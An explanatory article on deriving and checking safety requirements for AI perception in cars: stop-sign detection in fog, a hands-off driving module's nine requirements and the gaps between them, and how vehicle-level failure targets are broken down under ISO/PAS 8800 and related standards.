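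Synthetic images can fill gaps, and the developers used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. But they found the shortage of rainy images by looking at rain on its own, so adding more corrects the total without ensuring that any of them show, say, a damaged sign in glare. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a more manageable approach, which starts with one set of conditions, such as sunshine, and adds others step by step. They leave out conditions that do not affect the network, such as air temperature, and record the omission. This shortens the list, but each omission needs evidence.

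Hawkins's four criteria for data are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) lists others from ISO/PAS 8800, including independence, which means that information does not leak between datasets. Developers violate it if they put successive frames of one video into both the training and test sets, because the network has then practically seen the test images. Using the same streets for both can have a similar effect. The paper cites a study in which map-building networks performed significantly worse when researchers separated the datasets by location. Hawkins does not say whether the internal test images came from separate drives. Keeping all frames from a vehicle's approach to a sign in one dataset would avoid one source of leakage and let testers measure misses per sign.

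### Choosing a model and testing it in fog

The developers use YOLO ("you only look once"), a widely used type of object detector. To save training time, they start with the weights of a network from an autonomous truck, because they consider the driving scenes similar. DR1 to DR5 do not cover the data used to train the truck's network, so a gap in those data could affect the new network.

They train many candidates and use the internal test data to find those that satisfy MLR1 and MLR2. They then choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. Hawkins says they compare the candidates by mean average precision, a single score that cannot show this trade-off. In the journal version, Paterson and colleagues show it by plotting the candidates against SR1 and SR2 separately.

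The independent team that builds the verification dataset deliberately includes many extreme conditions, and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Fog is a particular concern with this car's camera. Hawkins wants the network to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but he reports no human score.

The fog test uses a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. It blends every pixel with a uniform fog colour:

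new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

A haze level ε of 0 leaves the image unchanged, and a level of 1 turns it into a solid colour. Hawkins reports that the chosen model kept a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, where half the original contrast remains. The journal paper calls its plot of this result an illustrative example, so the result helps explain the method but is not evidence about a real stop-sign detector.

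*DeepCert* reports real experiments on networks that classify small images of German speed signs. The network that was most accurate on clear images, at 98.8%, did worse than a slightly less accurate one once haze exceeded about 0.7. Both networks also seemed almost immune to haze for one class of sign because they assigned even a blank image to that class, so a network can get a good robustness score for a class just by defaulting to it.

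A driver or vehicle engineer could not yet use a haze level of 0.5 as a limit, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, whereas the formula treats all pixels alike. In the standard model of light in fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is roughly the distance at which 5% of it remains. In this model, a sign 80 metres away reaches a haze level of 0.5 when visibility is about 350 metres. If visibility were 100 metres, the car would have to come within about 23 metres of the sign before the haze level fell to 0.5. Hawkins's feature table does not define "low", "medium" or "high" fog, so it is unclear which of these levels the network has passed.

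Hawkins's single iteration ends with this result, but he lists the options for another in his summary. If the car has to drive in thicker fog, the team can return to DR5 and collect more foggy images. Synthetic fog is cheaper, but if the same formula generates the fog in both the training and verification images, the network may learn to handle that synthetic fog rather than real fog.

Another option is to change the design. Paterson, Wu and colleagues suggest switching between networks as haze increases, which requires a sensor that measures haze. The pre-processing step could also reject images above the tested haze level and trigger a safe response from the car. This would add an AI safety requirement that traces to a cause of error.

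The third option is to negotiate a narrower limit on fog with the vehicle engineers. The AI team would record the failure in fog above 0.5 in its list of known insufficiencies, and the vehicle engineers would have to ensure the function is unavailable in thicker fog. Dropping the "high" level of fog would also reduce the feature table from 1,728 combinations to 1,296, which is still more than the roughly 1,200 stop signs in a balanced dataset.

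## Requirements from several sources: the case of hands-off driving

Hawkins derives most of his requirements from a single figure, the number of stop signs a car may miss. Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, draw on several sources to derive nine requirements for a module that decides where drivers may take their hands off the wheel.

The hands-off function is a Level 2 system, which means it steers the car but the driver must supervise it throughout. It works only in certain conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), for example on divided highways with clear lane markings and at moderate speeds. The module uses several types of sensor to check whether the car is inside the ODD, and the car offers hands-off driving only if it is.

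### A hazard with a QM rating

Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a car on a road that resembles a motorway and lies close to a real one. The module wrongly locates the car on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The function then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

Abbaspour and colleagues rate this unintended activation S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262, which makes it QM. They reason that a Level 2 driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. One class higher on any of the three scales would make it ASIL A. The rating also assumes that drivers know where the function is allowed to run, and they concede that drivers may not know this. A driver could reasonably take the offer of the function as a sign that the road is suitable.

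Under ISO 21448, by contrast, engineers must assess the remaining risk of any event that can injure someone (S above 0) and is not controllable in general (C above 0). They don't consider exposure in this first step, so the rarity of the situation, which helped keep the rating at QM, makes no difference. The false offer is rated S2 and C2, so it needs a full assessment.

In their example, Abbaspour and colleagues assume the remaining risk is too high. They therefore add a vehicle-level requirement to use diverse types of sensing to keep the car within a geofence, a boundary on a digital map around the permitted roads. They allocate this requirement to the perception module. Because the module contains AI and now has a safety requirement to meet, they apply ISO/PAS 8800.

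### Working down from the car and up from the network

According to Ansys, teams can derive requirements under Clause 9 by combining top-down and bottom-up approaches. In the top-down approach, they start with hazards of the whole vehicle and use established methods, such as fault tree analysis, to work down to the AI component. In the bottom-up approach, they start with properties of AI, such as generalization, robustness and explainability, and determine which need a requirement.

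Top-down and bottom-up derivation compensate for each other's weaknesses. Top-down derivation shows why a requirement matters, but it can miss weaknesses peculiar to neural networks. Bottom-up derivation finds those weaknesses, but identifying a property such as robustness does not by itself establish how robust the network has to be.

The table gives one requirement from each source that Abbaspour and colleagues use, with its number in their list.

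| Source | Requirement |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 requirement | 1: Combine at least three independent types of sensing (GPS, camera and radar) to verify that the car is within the geofence |
| AI safety properties | 3: Classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time in normal day and night conditions, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Safety analysis | 5: Compute a confidence score for being inside the ODD at least five times a second; if it falls below 0.80, request a safe state within 100 milliseconds |
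| Functional insufficiencies | 6: Check the camera and GPS every ten minutes; if the camera is off by more than 2 pixels or GPS by more than 10 metres, recalibrate or switch to other sensors |
| On-board measures | 8: Combine sensor data at least ten times a second; if confidence stays below 0.75 for over 100 milliseconds, reduce speed and alert the driver |
| Off-board measures | 9: Update the map and geofence from a server at least every 24 hours |

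Requirements 1 and 5 are derived from the top down. Requirement 1 restates the vehicle-level requirement in terms of particular sensors. Requirement 5 comes from a system-level analysis of what happens if the module fails to detect that the car is about to leave the ODD. The safe state consists of an alert to take over and a controlled deceleration.

Requirements 3 and 6 come from the bottom up. Requirement 3 expresses reliability, one of the example's three AI safety properties. Robustness leads to requirement 2, which limits the drop in accuracy to less than 1% when GPS is up to 5 metres off, the camera image is noisy or the weather is moderately bad. Fairness here concerns roads rather than people, and leads to requirement 4, which allows accuracy to differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads.

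The on-board and off-board measures protect the module against failures outside it, such as a sensor that stops sending data or an outdated map.

### Gaps between the requirements

Every requirement has a traceable origin, as Clause 9 requires, but traceability does not ensure that the requirements work together. For example, requirement 2 covers GPS errors of up to 5 metres, while requirement 6 calls for action only above 10. Requirement 7 is meant to catch gradual drift, but it applies only if the position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds. If the position drifted by 0.8 metres a minute, it would be off by 8 metres, or more than two motorway lanes, after ten minutes without triggering requirement 6 or 7. By then, requirement 2 would no longer guarantee the module's accuracy.

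The two confidence thresholds are also hard to reconcile. Requirement 5 triggers a safe state as soon as confidence falls below 0.80, so the car should already be slowing down when confidence reaches the 0.75 threshold in requirement 8. The second threshold is useful only if it applies to a different score, and Abbaspour and colleagues do not specify whether it does.

A safeguard can itself create a hazard. When the check under requirement 7 detects drift, the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less until calibration is restored. Slowing down this much on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision, but the example includes no hazard analysis of this response.

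The most important omission is a separate limit on false offers, the error with which the case began. None of the nine requirements sets one, although Abbaspour and colleagues recommend activation logic that gives priority to avoiding false offers. Requirement 3 counts them together with failures to offer the function on a permitted road, which are only an inconvenience. If 99% of the test driving took place on permitted roads, a module that always reported "inside" would reach the required 99% accuracy.

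### One error in ten hours

That module would still fail the other half of requirement 3, because the requirement's two limits are far apart. At the minimum rate of five outputs a second, the module makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% allows 1,800 of them to be wrong, but the second limit allows only one, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.9994%. If every output counts separately, the 99% limit has no effect.

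The limits are compatible if a "false classification" means a whole episode of wrong outputs. But a module could then satisfy both limits and still allow hands-off driving on the wrong road for 1,800 outputs in a row, which is six minutes, or 10 kilometres at 100 km/h. Testers would need a definition of an episode and a limit on its length.

Even the stricter limit allows errors far more often than the car's risk target allows undesired events. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one error per 1,000 kilometres, so other safeguards and circumstances would have to prevent 999 out of 1,000 errors from leading to such an event.

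As an invented example, suppose one error in ten makes the car offer hands-off driving on an unsuitable road, and half of the drivers accept. On one in ten of these drives the car starts to leave its lane, and one driver in five fails to correct it. The combined factor is 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/1,000, which is just enough if the undesired event is a collision. But Abbaspour and colleagues also count unsafe exits from the ODD. If hands-off driving on an unsuitable road is itself the undesired event, only the first two factors reduce the rate. The car would then have one event per 20,000 kilometres, 50 times the target rate.

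Abbaspour and colleagues plan to close such gaps after testing. Developers would give each requirement a measurable quantity, such as the rate of wrong classifications or the delay before the system reaches a safe state, and measure it across many scenarios. They would then estimate the remaining risk and compare it with the target. If the risk were too high, they would tighten the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 or combining sensor data more often, and test again.

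Raising the threshold would catch wrong classifications with a confidence score between 0.80 and 0.85, but would also cause more unnecessary alerts and braking on permitted roads. It would not catch a wrong classification with a score of 0.95. The frequency of such errors depends on whether the score is well calibrated, meaning that classifications with a score of 0.80 are correct about 80% of the time. The nine requirements cover the calibration of the sensors but not of the score.

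Abbaspour and colleagues call their derivation a proof of concept and report no test results. Their thresholds show what AI safety requirements can look like, but another team would have to justify its own values.

### Who breaks down the target for the whole car?

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 wrongly takes for granted the missing calculation between the car's target and the module's limit at Level 3. The paper describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. ISO 21448 calls for the calculation at Level 3 and above, but BMW's engineers and their co-authors find it vague about how to do this because it only mentions the essential statistical methods.

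They see no such problem at Level 2, because the driver is a fallback. Their example is a lane-keeping system. A violent steering movement would overwhelm the driver, so a simple limiter, developed to ASIL D, prevents it. The driver can probably handle a gentle drift out of the lane, so engineers can set a tolerable failure rate for the whole car, such as one in 1,000 hours, and check it in road tests.

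The hands-off case weakens this distinction. It is a Level 2 function, but the driver is not holding the wheel and may not know that the road is unsuitable. Abbaspour and colleagues also give a target for the car and a limit for the module, but do not derive one from the other.

When the target is strict, testing the whole car cannot practically replace breaking the target down into requirements for individual modules. To show with 95% confidence that a car has at most one undesired event per million kilometres, testers would need to drive about 3 million kilometres without an event, which takes 30,000 hours at 100 km/h. Showing with the same confidence that the module meets its limit of one error in ten hours would take only about 30 error-free hours.

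The BMW framework reduces the testing by using redundancy. In its example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, the engineers estimate their failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote fails if at least two sensors fail together:

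p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Without knowledge of the individual sensors, the team would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many encounters.

This saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which would be hard to defend for the hands-off module. A road that resembles a motorway may mislead both the camera and the radar, since both could correctly detect several lanes and a central barrier. GPS could distinguish the road from a motorway, but only with an accurate map. Requirement 1 specifies three independent types of sensing, but the module may depend on GPS alone in the situation that prompted the requirement.

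Defenders of ISO/PAS 8800 can reply that the breakdown is outside its scope. ISO (2024) limits the document to risks from errors of AI elements and leaves vehicle-level targets to other standards. One is ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving, whose draft contains an informative annex on AI safety.

This is a fair reply to the criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 is incomplete, since a specification for AI elements cannot set the acceptable risk for a whole car. But it does not answer the practical complaint, because naming the people responsible for the breakdown does not tell them how to do it.

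### A project to divide up a failure rate

A new international project is meant to provide numerical failure limits. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state media report from September 8, experts from China and the United States jointly lead the project, with specialists from Germany, France, Japan and other countries participating. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, says automated driving may have at most one failure per 10,000 hours of operation. The project is supposed to divide this rate among AI subsystems in different scenarios.

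At 100 km/h, one failure in 10,000 hours is one per million kilometres, which matches Abbaspour and colleagues' example target. If a car had ten AI subsystems and a failure of any one could cause an incident, their failure rates would add, so splitting the target equally would allow each subsystem one failure per 100,000 hours. The hands-off module's limit of one error in ten hours is 10,000 times higher. Redundancy would relax the limits for individual subsystems, but only to the extent that their failures are independent.

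Li does not define a failure, so it is unclear how strict the target is. A rate of one per 10,000 hours would be poor if it counted collisions, but extremely hard to achieve if it counted wrong outputs. The lane-centring example by Shahbeigi and colleagues starts from a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 10,000 times lower than Li's target.

The Chinese report gives no ISO number and does not mention ISO/PAS 8800, although it criticises existing standards for offering only general principles. Two ISO projects cover similar ground. One is a planned technical report on methods and metrics, but technical reports only provide information, while Li's project is supposed to set requirements. The other is the new Part 2 on AI safety, which ISO (2026) intends for any application, while Li's project concentrates on automated driving. The Chinese-American project could become one of the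 later, more detailed parts of that series, but no public record confirms this.

Even with better numbers, a team could not be sure it had thought of everything. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, conclude that some uncertainty will inevitably remain in assurance arguments because AI-based systems and their environments are so complex. To reduce it, they recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which allow more rigorous claims about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent.

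For the hands-off module, such a model could list every known cause of a false offer, including an outdated map, a drifting GPS position and a road that resembles a motorway. Engineers could then check that a requirement covers each cause, which would probably have exposed the gap between 5 and 10 metres of GPS error. They could not check causes that nobody had thought of, so Burton and colleagues also call for an iterative approach that makes clear how strong each safety claim is. A team would have to disclose which figures behind its risk estimate come from tests and which are assumptions, such as the share of drivers who correct the steering in time.
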